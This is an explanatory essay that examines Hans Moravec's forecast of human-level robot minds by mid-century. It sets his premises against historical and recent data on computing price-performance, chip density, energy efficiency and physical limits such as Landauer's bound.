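# Can the doubling of computing power give robots human-level minds by mid-century?

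## The forecast and the ideas behind it

In his 1999 *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that by 2050 robot "brains" executing 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence. The 2050 date comes from the article's subtitle, but in the text Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

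The forecast grew out of Moravec's explanation for why robots had disappointed. In the 1950s, experts saw computers do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks and expected robots to be cleaning floors within a decade or two. Moravec thought the comparison had misled them. People are very bad at arithmetic, a skill too recent for evolution to have shaped, so even a feeble computer can beat them at it. But evolution honed seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, and a machine needs enormous amounts of computation to match those skills. Others now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. In his account, arms and wheels good enough for manual work already existed, but robots lacked a computer fast enough to do the work of an animal's brain. Computers were getting faster for the money every year.

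### Moravec and the robots of his time

Moravec was born in Austria in 1948 and built his first robot at the age of ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography*. He earned his doctorate at Stanford University in 1980 and moved that year to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where he ran the Mobile Robot Lab. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial vehicles that navigate by camera. He presented the forecast in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and, a decade later, *Robot*.

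The robots Moravec knew were slow and easily lost. The Stanford Research Institute (now SRI) developed one of them, Shakey, from 1966 to 1972. Shakey could plan a route and rearrange simple objects, and according to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*, it was the first mobile robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings. Moravec's own doctoral project was the Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table with a television camera on top. He wrote in *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (1981) that the cart rolled one metre, stopped, took pictures and computed for a long time before rolling again. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, and a 20-metre course with three or four swerves around obstacles took about five hours.

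Mobile robots were much better by the 1990s. In July 1995, a Carnegie Mellon minivan called Navlab 5 steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles between Pittsburgh and San Diego, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). Research robots mapped office corridors and drove through them for days before becoming disoriented. But customers wanted six months without trouble, and most of the mobile robots that factories bought still followed wires under the floor.

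### Units of speed, price and growth

A *controller* is the computer that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. It can be on the robot or elsewhere. Shakey and the Cart, for example, received their commands by radio from mainframes, the large shared computers of the day. If a camera supplies ten pictures a second, a controller that executes a billion instructions per second can use 100 million of them on each picture. A controller that executes a million per second can use only 100,000, which is one instruction for every ten pixels in a million-pixel picture.

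Moravec measured speed in *MIPS*, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a small step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. Apple's 1999 iBook laptop reached 500 MIPS. His figure for the human brain was 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second, which is the number in the article's subtitle.

MIPS is a loose unit. Moravec rated the KL10, the computer that controlled the Cart, at 1.5 MIPS in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) and at 1 MIPS in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). Les Earnest, a former executive officer of the laboratory that owned the machine, put it at about 2.5 MIPS in *Stanford Cart* (2012).

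Chip makers now more often quote *FLOP/s*, floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 2.5 by 0.4 is one operation, and a chip that does 10 trillion of them in a second runs at 10^13 FLOP/s. MIPS and FLOP/s are only roughly comparable, because some instructions do no arithmetic, while a single instruction on a modern chip may carry out many multiplications at once. A FLOP/s figure also needs a stated precision, the number of binary digits the chip keeps for each number, because a chip usually does more operations per second when it keeps fewer digits.

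*Price-performance* is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. In the early 1980s a VAX computer cost $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer ran at the same speed, so price-performance had risen a hundredfold, from 10 MIPS per million dollars to 1,000. Moravec used the difference between speed and price-performance to explain why artificial intelligence had seemed to stand still while computing advanced rapidly. He argued that from 1960 to 1990 researchers used the gains to get cheaper and more numerous machines, and the power available to any one program stayed near 1 MIPS. Individual machines got faster only after 1990.

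*Doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double, and it means little unless the quantity is named. Moravec mostly used speed for a given price, which by his count doubled every year in the 1990s. At that rate, a decade brings ten doublings, a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. With a doubling time of two years, it brings five doublings, a factor of 32. In *Robots*, the notes to a slide talk, Moravec wrote that robot controllers double in processing power every year or two. That is different from speed for a given price, since a manufacturer can always fit a cheaper chip and keep the savings. Moore's law is the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady interval. It does not directly give speed or price.

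The last two terms are easy to confuse. *Running compute* is the number of operations per second that a finished system needs while it acts. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to produce the system by learning. Moravec's 1998 paper gives the example of Sphinx II, a speech-recognition program that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing circuitry. It had first been trained automatically on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. A customer who buys such a program benefits from the training without repeating it.

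Moravec expected robots to work the same way. Computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, would do the learning, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every machine. For illustration, suppose a robot has a 1,000-MIPS controller, and a factory computer a thousand times faster trains its software for 30 days. The factory computer runs 10^12 instructions per second for about 2.6 million seconds, so training takes about 2.6 × 10^18 instructions. The robot's own controller would need 82 years to do that work, but it can run the finished software at 1,000 MIPS. Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for a human brain measures running compute and doesn't specify how much training would have to come first.

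### The argument in five premises

Moravec never numbered his premises. Put in order, the articles he published between 1998 and 2003 contain five of them and a conclusion:

1. Computing power per dollar doubles every one to two years.
2. This doubling will continue for decades.
3. A computing speed can express the work that a brain does. For the human brain it is about 100 million MIPS.
4. If a robot's controller has the computing speed of an animal's brain, engineers can give the robot roughly that animal's abilities.
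5. At human scale, engineers can add abstraction and generalisation.

Therefore robots with human-level minds will arrive by about the middle of the 21st century.

The speed in premise 3 is a *brain equivalent*, meaning enough computing power to reproduce what a brain does without simulating each of its cells. Moravec estimated it by comparing the retina with robot vision programs and scaling up. He openly stated two underlying philosophical assumptions: that the structure and behaviour of living things arise entirely from physical law, and that a computer can simulate physical law. He granted that brilliant people could disagree about these assumptions, but he knew of no good scientific evidence against either.

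The argument depends most on premise 4, the step from speed to ability. Moravec defended it by analogy with evolution. In the slide notes, he estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every fifteen million years since the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms 550 million years ago. Robot controllers were doubling every year or two, roughly ten million times as fast. Natural intelligence had evolved in small steps, through a chain of animals that could each survive. Engineers could develop machines in the same way, and so, Moravec wrote in 2000, this path "demands no great theories or insights", though they might help.

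Moravec expected sales of simple robots to fund the development of more capable ones. A vacuum cleaner that sold well would pay for a cleaner with arms, and eventually for what he called a *universal robot*, a mass-produced machine as big as a person that its owner could program for almost any simple chore. Early universal robots would follow their programs as rigidly as lizards follow instinct. Later ones would learn from reward like mice, and then rehearse their actions in a simulated world like monkeys. The argument therefore depends on sales as well as computing power, because Moravec thought the simulators alone would take thousands of programmers, who would have to be paid.

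Premise 5 is about what the monkey-like robot would still lack. *Abstraction* is finding the rule or structure that different cases share and reasoning with it apart from those cases. *Generalisation* is doing well on cases unlike those a system was programmed for or trained on. If a robot that has stacked plates and boxes works out that the widest thing goes at the bottom, it has abstracted, and if it can then stack flowerpots, it has generalised.

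Moravec expected to get both by joining two sorts of program. Programs that reasoned with symbols had existed since the 1950s, and by the time of *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), many outperformed people in narrow fields. But their symbols were connected to the world only through a human user. A medical diagnosis program, for example, needs a doctor to examine the patient, type in the symptoms and carry out the treatment. The monkey-like robot would already have a simulation of its surroundings that its sensors kept correcting, so a symbol for a cup would be tied to the actual cup on the table. If a reasoning program were added, the robot could test a general idea about everyday action on particular cases in the simulation. Moravec modeled this on a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter of IBM wrote in 1959, which checked special cases on diagrams before trying to prove a general theorem.

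Premises 1, 2 and 3 concern hardware, with premise 3 setting the speed required. Premises 4 and 5 concern software, since somebody must write or train the programs that turn speed into ability. The hardware premises alone imply only that computers as fast as a human brain will eventually be cheap. This is a much weaker claim than the forecast of a working mind, because even a 100-million-MIPS computer would need the right program. Moravec's dates reflect the difference. In 1998 Moravec expected the hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s, while the 1999 article forecast the humanlike robot for 2040.

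Mistakes in the two halves of the argument also have very different consequences. If the brain needs ten times the speed Moravec supposed, the hardware arrives a little over three doublings late, or roughly three to seven years at the rates in premise 1. But if speed does not bring ability with it, further doublings won't solve the problem. Moravec wrote that, in that case, robots would still lack particular animal or human skills even after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. Scientists would then have to isolate the ability that brains have and computers lack. In 1999 he saw no evidence of any such missing principle.

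## What doubles, and how fast

The first premise of the argument is that computing power per dollar doubles every one to two years. People often call this Moore's law, but they also use that name for growth in the number of components on a chip, the speed of a single processor, computing power per watt, and the world's total computing power. For several decades all five grew at similar rates, so using one name for them mattered little. Their growth rates diverged after about 2005, and doubling times measured since then range from under a year to about twenty years.

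### Components on a chip

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He wanted to know how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each component. A fuller chip spreads the cost of packaging over more components, but it is also more likely to contain a defect and be scrapped, so the cheapest number lies in between. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year since the first chips, and he extrapolated from only a handful of data points to 65,000 by 1975, a little over ten doublings in ten years.

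In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised the rate in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. He traced the growth to larger chips, smaller components and layouts that wasted less space. He expected the gains from layout to run out, and the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. That forecast held up well. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, has 80 billion. That is a 35-million-fold increase, or 25 doublings in 51 years.

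The popular figure of 18 months came from another Intel executive, David House. He was estimating how fast chip performance would grow as chips gained more transistors and each transistor switched faster.

### Moravec's price series

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) used data he had compiled himself to plot how many MIPS $1,000 would buy on about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The earliest were mechanical calculators, followed by electromechanical calculators and then computers built with vacuum tubes, transistors and finally chips. The series starts half a century before the first chip, so it does not depend on Moore's law in the strict sense.

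On Moravec's graph, each major division of the vertical axis is a thousandfold increase, so steady doubling gives a straight line. Moravec found a line that curved upwards, which means the doubling time was getting shorter. Calculation became a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, which is ten doublings of four years each. From 1940 to 1980, the computing available at a given cost rose a millionfold, or twenty doublings of two years each. He put the doubling time at 18 months for the 1980s and 12 months for the late 1990s.

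Moravec attributed the speed-up to competition. Computer makers had come to treat the usual pace as a target, and those that fell behind it lost business. They also used computers to design computers, and the time to bring out a new generation fell from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. Moravec saw no sign of growth slowing and thought, based on the graph, that doubling times might get even shorter.

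The 12-month figure is the weakest of the three because it rests on the fewest years. The $1,000 machine of 1990 ran at 1 MIPS, and the personal computers of 1997 exceeded 100 MIPS. That is 6.6 doublings in seven years, or one every 1.05 years. But Moravec described the personal computers that researchers used in the 1990s as costing a few thousand dollars. If the 1997 machine cost $2,000, its higher price accounts for one of those doublings, and the doubling time becomes 1.24 years. Extrapolating the rate over three decades greatly magnifies a small error like this.

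The economist William Nordhaus compiled a longer series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), running from hand calculation in the 19th century to the computers of 2006. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. That is 41 to 46 doublings. If all of them had come after 1940, each would have taken 1.4 to 1.6 years on average. Some came earlier, so the actual post-war doubling time is a bit longer. Moravec's rates give an average doubling time of about 1.7 years between 1940 and 1997, but this is only partly independent support because Nordhaus drew on some of Moravec's data.

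Computing's energy efficiency followed a similar trend. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011) that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009. The trends are linked because a smaller transistor costs less to make and takes less energy to switch. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger later reported that efficiency at full load doubled more slowly after 2000, every two and a half years or a little more.

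### Why single processors stopped getting much faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance is a measure of the charge the transistor must move each time, and frequency is how often it switches.

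Suppose a new generation of chips has transistors 0.7 times as long and as wide as the last. Each takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power is 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half what it was. With twice as many transistors at half the power each, the chip gives off the same heat as before. So for three decades, each new generation of chips had more transistors and a faster clock without running hotter.

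The voltage could not keep falling. A transistor is a switch that turns off when the voltage on its control terminal drops below a threshold. To run a chip at a lower voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too, which lets more current leak through the transistor while it is supposed to be off. The leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. By the early 2000s, leakage wasted a substantial share of a chip's power, so designers held the voltage at around one volt.

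With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives a power per transistor of 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about what it was before. Since the chip has twice as many transistors, it gives off twice the heat. Even if designers keep the frequency the same, heat rises by 40% in each generation. In 2004, Intel had Pentium 4 processors running at 3.8 billion cycles per second. It cancelled their planned successor that year, and in 2005 it began selling chips with two processors. The clock speeds of desktop computers have not doubled since.

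John Hennessy and David Patterson tracked the effect on the speed of a single processor in the sixth edition of their textbook *Computer Architecture* (2017). Speed grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth fell to 23% a year until 2011, then to about 12% until 2015, and then to 3.5%, at which speed takes twenty years to double. By then, Moravec's forecast was untenable as a claim about single processors.

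### Parallel chips and shorter numbers

Chip makers still had more transistors to use every two years, and they used them to put more processors on each chip. Moravec had expected chips with many processors, so this was no surprise to him. But two processors do twice the work of one only if the program can be divided between them. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out the limit in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a program's work can run in parallel on *n* processors, the program speeds up by a factor of

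1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If 95% of a program can run in parallel (*p* = 0.95), the program never runs more than 20 times as fast as it does on one processor, however many processors are added, because the remaining 5% has to run step by step.

Parallel processing suits some parts of a robot's work better than others. Finding the edges in a camera image divides up almost perfectly, because the program can examine each patch without waiting for results from the others. Graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of simple processors for drawing pixels, are good at this kind of work. They are also good at running neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time. A program that has to finish each step before starting the next gains very little from GPUs.

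The other change was to use shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers is smaller than one for 32-bit numbers, so more of them fit on a chip, and each number takes half as long to fetch from memory. Neural networks tolerate the extra rounding. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware.

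A comparison of two Nvidia chips shows how much lower-precision arithmetic has contributed to gains in computation per dollar. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and the H100 cost $34,000, six times as much, in 2022. Epoch AI credits the H100 with seventeen times as much computation per dollar. But its data on chip speeds show the P100 doing about 10^13 ordinary 32-bit operations per second and the H100 doing 6.7 × 10^13. That is less than seven times the speed for six times the price, so buyers who needed 32-bit arithmetic gained almost nothing per dollar in six years. At 16 bits, the H100 is about fifty times as fast as the P100, or roughly eight times as fast per dollar. The seventeenfold figure fits if it also takes into account the H100's ability to work with 8-bit numbers.

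Shorter numbers alone cannot explain a fiftyfold gain. The H100 also has tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once and do little else. Moravec's series does not include such gains, because he rated computers on general-purpose work. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for general-purpose work. The advertised speed of an AI chip is closer to Deep Blue's chess rating, so it is a fair measure only for a robot that runs a neural network.

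At a fixed precision of 16 bits, the speed of AI chips has doubled every 2.3 years, according to Epoch AI. With shorter number formats and specialized circuits, it has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, doubling roughly every year and a half. Most of the easy gains from shorter numbers were gone by 2025, because the common formats had already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

### Speed per dollar and per watt now

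The important figure for premise 1 is speed per dollar, and Epoch AI gives two growth rates for it. According to its overview, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years across generations of AI chips since the early 2010s. That is slower than any post-war rate in Moravec's series and outside the one-to-two-year range his argument assumes. But for the chips that companies bought between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, Epoch AI found growth of 49% a year after inflation, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

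The shorter figure deserves less weight. It covers only three years, and performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's own margin of error runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. One advantage of the calculation is that it multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself make a chip look better. But it relies on the peak speeds in the makers' specifications, and real programs often run well below those.

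These are data-centre chips that sell for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars each, whereas Moravec measured the computing power that $1,000 would buy. Graphics cards for home computers are closer to that price. Nvidia launched the GeForce GTX 280 in 2008 at $649 and the RTX 4090 in 2022 at $1,599. In Epoch AI's data, the GTX 280 does 6.2 × 10^11 operations per second at 32 bits and the RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10^13. Speed per dollar therefore rose 54-fold in a little over fourteen years, doubling every 2.5 years, without adjusting for inflation. Two cards are thin evidence, but the result agrees with the longer of the two Epoch AI figures.

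A battery-powered robot also has to limit its power use, and published estimates of how fast computing becomes more energy-efficient conflict. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for speed per watt, which is what growth of 40% a year implies. Epoch AI's 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, which implies a doubling every 2.5 years. Anything between two and 2.7 years seems defensible. All of these are slower than the 1.6 years that Koomey and colleagues measured up to 2009.

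Epoch AI adds that speed per watt and speed per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips draws roughly as much power as it did years ago. If the same is true of the smaller chips in robots, a manufacturer that spends the same amount on each new controller will get a faster one that doesn't drain the battery any faster.

### The world's stock of computing

Total computing power is growing much faster than any of these. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) that the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, doubling every 18 months. AI chip capacity has grown about twice as fast. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling about every ten months.

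In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. New capacity here means the capacity that chip makers sell each quarter, which adds to the existing stock. According to Epoch AI, this capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a seven-month doubling time started in 2022 and so included that surge. If quarterly sales kept doubling every nine months, the total stock would eventually double at that rate too.

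Capacity can grow because companies spend more on chips or because each dollar buys more, and the Epoch AI sales data can separate the two. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, spending rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion in constant dollars, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, so spending accounts for most of the growth. Measured from the first quarter of 2024, the two contributed almost equally. Spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, because the switch to Blackwell falls inside the shorter period.

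*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year, which is again a doubling every nine months, while the cost of their hardware has grown 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar has therefore grown about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every 2.5 years.

A company that needs one controller for one robot benefits only from the improvement in computing power per dollar. Somebody else's purchase of a hundred thousand chips doesn't make that controller faster, and may make it more expensive. Epoch AI describes how demand for AI chips pushed up the price of memory for phones, cars and game consoles in 2025, and robots need memory too. The growing stock of chips does help robots by providing the compute to train their software. Of the computers in Moravec's plan, only those at the factory have grown at the nine-month rate.

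### Forty years at four rates

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in computing power over the period of Moravec's forecast. For example, if computing power doubles every 1.5 years, it doubles 26.7 times in 40 years, growing by a factor of about 107 million.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 40 years | Growth in 40 years | A quantity that has grown at about this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
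| 1 year | 40 | 1.1 trillion | Speed per dollar in the late 1990s, by Moravec's count |
| 1.5 years | 26.7 | 107 million | Speed per dollar in the 1980s, by Moravec's count |
| 2 years | 20 | 1.05 million | Components per chip since the 1970s |
| 2.5 years | 16 | 65,536 | AI chip performance per dollar since the early 2010s |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 17 million. Moravec estimates that the human brain is 100 million times as fast as a $1,000 computer was in 1990. If speed doubled every 1.5 years, $1,000 would buy a computer as fast as the brain by 2030. If it doubled every 2.5 years, a $1,000 computer in 2030 would still be too slow by a factor of about 1,500, and catching up would take another 26 years.

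## Whether the doubling can continue to 2050

Moravec's second premise is that computing power will keep doubling for decades. In 1998 he defended it mainly by pointing out that engineers had predicted the end of progress in chips before, with detailed reasons, and had been wrong. Manufacturers have since come much closer to physical limits, and it is now possible to estimate roughly how many more doublings each limit allows.

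### Moravec's reply to predictions of the end

By the mid-1970s a chip held about ten thousand components, and its finest details were close to 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. Moravec recalled that experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips could not shrink much further. The details were already barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Each component contained so few of the impurity atoms that give silicon its electrical properties that the engineers expected chance variation to make most components faulty soon. They also warned that chips would get too hot and that radiation was already corrupting the smaller memory cells.

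Manufacturers solved all of these problems by switching to shorter-wavelength light, placing the impurities more precisely, lowering voltages and finding non-radioactive packaging. According to Moravec, solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but engineers busy perfecting the established process had barely noticed them. Once the need was acute, companies spent enormous sums to bring the solutions into production.

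In 1996 scientific magazines and national newspapers again warned that progress might end within a decade. As circuit details shrank towards 0.1 micrometres, wiring would crowd out the components, and electrons would "tunnel" out of the tiny transistors, a quantum effect that lets a particle cross a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Moravec again answered that new devices already existed in laboratories and that a rich industry would perfect them when it had to.

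Moravec turned out to be about half right. One solution to leaking transistors was the FinFET, whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate, which switches the transistor on and off, can surround it on three sides. Researchers at Berkeley built early versions in the late 1990s, and Intel put them into production in 2011, much as Moravec's account would predict. But nobody solved the heat problem in the same way. Clock speeds stopped rising in about 2005, very close to the date in the 1996 warnings.

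The two failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they look, because engineers in the 1970s had far more room to shrink components. Their 3-micrometre lines were about 5,500 times as wide as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, while a modern gate about 15 nanometres (0.015 micrometres) long is only about 28 times as long as that unit.

### What became of the successors

Moravec expected new devices to take over, starting with single-electron transistors and quantum dots, tiny structures that exploit the wave nature of electrons and work better as they shrink. He thought that at about 10 nanometres they would work at room temperature, with over a thousand times the density of 1998 circuits and possibly a thousand times the speed. He expected them to start appearing on chips towards the end of the following decade.

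Quantum dots, single-electron transistors and single-molecule switches have not replaced the conventional transistor in commercial processors. Quantum dots improve the colours of television screens, and physicists use single-electron transistors as very sensitive charge detectors. Single-molecule switches, which Moravec thought might pack a billion times more circuitry into a given volume, have stayed in the laboratory.

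Moravec wrote that a quantum computer with a thousand or more qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could tackle problems far beyond any ordinary computer. IBM built a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023, but its error rate was too high for the long calculations he had in mind. Quantum computers also speed up only certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, and there is no known way for them to speed up most of a robot's work. Moravec expected humanlike robots to arrive without help from molecular or quantum computers, but his argument relied on something replacing the ordinary transistor if transistors stopped shrinking, and no replacement exists yet.

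### How small transistors can get

Manufacturers name each generation of their production process after a length, but that length no longer matches any measurement on the chip. In the 3-nanometre generation, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They cite an industry roadmap that projects this distance will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrink by the same proportion in length and width, 1.6 times as many will fit in the same area, which is less than one doubling.

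Ho and colleagues think physics permits more. Estimates of the smallest workable gate range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres. A whole transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, so the smallest transistor would be between 2.5 and 15 nanometres wide. Shrinking transistors from 48 nanometres to 15 would fit ten times as many into the same area, or 3.4 doublings. Shrinking them to 2.5 would allow 8.5 doublings, but only with gates 0.5 nanometres wide, the size of silicon's repeating crystal unit.

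In practice, transistor density is rising slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, N2, at the end of 2025. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that N2 fits about 15% more transistors into a given area than N3E, or up to 20% more on chips that contain only logic. TSMC had started making N3E chips two years earlier, so at that pace density would double every eight to ten years.

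The next full step is a process called A14. In July 2026, TSMC still expected to begin volume production of A14 in 2028, according to *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026). *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* (Schilling, 2026) puts A14's density 25% above that of N2P, a refinement of N2 planned for late 2026. At that rate, density would double every six years.

The rate is better when measured over a longer period. The processor in the 2019 iPhone had 90 to 95 million transistors per square millimetre, and PhoneArena's *Upcoming iPhones are going to rock. Here's why* (2025) forecast 310 to 330 million for the 2026 model. Density would then have doubled about every four years, still half the traditional pace.

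The usual reply is that manufacturers can stack several layers of circuitry, which puts more transistors into one package even if transistors stop shrinking. TSMC plans more stacking of memory and processors from 2029, according to Schilling. But the manufacturer has to make and pay for every layer, and heat from the inner layers has to escape through the others. Stacking therefore increases components per package more than it increases speed per dollar, the quantity Moravec's argument depends on.

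### The minimum energy of a computation

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information always costs some energy. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the cell into one fixed state, whatever it held before. The cell now has fewer possible states, and by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become more disordered to make up for that. They do so by absorbing heat. The least heat possible is

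E = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. In 2016 experimenters flipped a magnetic bit with only 44% more energy than that. The formula applies to very slow erasure, and a fast computer has to spend more.

Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes 7 × 10^-13 joules, which is 240 million times Landauer's minimum. Each operation involves many bits and needs somewhere between 500 and 50,000 transistor switchings, according to an estimate scaled up from Ho and colleagues' count for 4-bit arithmetic. If each switching used Landauer's minimum, the H100 would be between 5,000 and 500,000 times above the limit. That leaves room for 12 to 19 doublings,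 compared with 28 if an operation needed only one switching.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second, as Moravec estimated, it uses 2 × 10^-13 joules per instruction, a little under a third of what the H100 uses per operation. On these rough figures, a chip would need fewer than two doublings of efficiency beyond the H100 to do the same work on 20 watts. A robot could also use more power than the brain does if it carried a bigger battery.

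### The bound on conventional chips

A chip of the present kind can't run reliably near Landauer's minimum, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. Ho and colleagues therefore allow ten to a hundred times as much energy for a dependable switch. Wires add even more. Whenever a signal changes, the chip has to charge or discharge a wire, which takes energy roughly equal to the wire's capacitance times the voltage squared. Ho and colleagues estimate that a current chip has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, with a capacitance of 4.8 × 10^-17 farads. Charging that wire to 0.7 volts takes 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, about 8,000 times Landauer's minimum.

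Their model of the best possible conventional chip adds the two costs together. With one charged wire for every transistor that switches, the energy per operation is

E = *N* × (*Q* + *C* × *L* × *V*²),

where *N* is the number of transistors that switch, *Q* the energy of each switching, *C* the capacitance of a metre of wire, *L* the length of each wire and *V* the voltage. They gave every quantity a range instead of a single value. *N*, for example, runs from 30, for a bare 4-bit multiplier in which a tenth of the transistors switch at a time, to 3,000, for a chip with a lot of control circuitry. Wire length runs from 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew values at random many times to see what efficiencies came out.

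The central estimate of the limit on energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes sixteen times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at about 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings away. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 5.4 to 10 doublings. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2 to 2.7 years, it will reach the central estimate between about 2037 and 2043.

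The factor of sixteen may be too pessimistic for robots. As a rule of thumb, a 4-bit operation on a real chip takes about a quarter of the resources of a 16-bit one, so a robot whose software works with 4-bit numbers would have about two more doublings available.

Specialised chips are another commonly proposed way to keep the doubling going. Moravec wrote in 1998 that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task. Ho and colleagues reach a similar figure for the H100, which seems to use about ten times as many transistors per multiplication as the arithmetic alone requires. Removing all of that overhead would give a little over three doublings, but their bound already allows for chips with very little overhead, so manufacturers would reach the limit sooner without raising it.

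Moving the limit would require different hardware. Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information, so a *reversible* computer, which keeps enough information to work backwards from each result to its inputs, could in principle use less energy than that minimum. Ho and colleagues leave out such machines, as well as chips that compute inside their memory or send signals with light. Any of these might extend the doubling, but as of 2026 none is a general replacement for conventional processors.

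### Fetching data from memory

A processor also uses energy to fetch numbers from memory. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as doing arithmetic with it.

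If a robot runs a neural network of a billion 16-bit numbers ten times a second and reads every number from memory each time, the reading takes 0.8 watts. The arithmetic, at two operations per number, takes 0.003 watts. A data centre can reduce the energy this takes per customer by fetching each number once and using it for many customers at the same time, but a robot's own controller can't do this because it serves only one robot.

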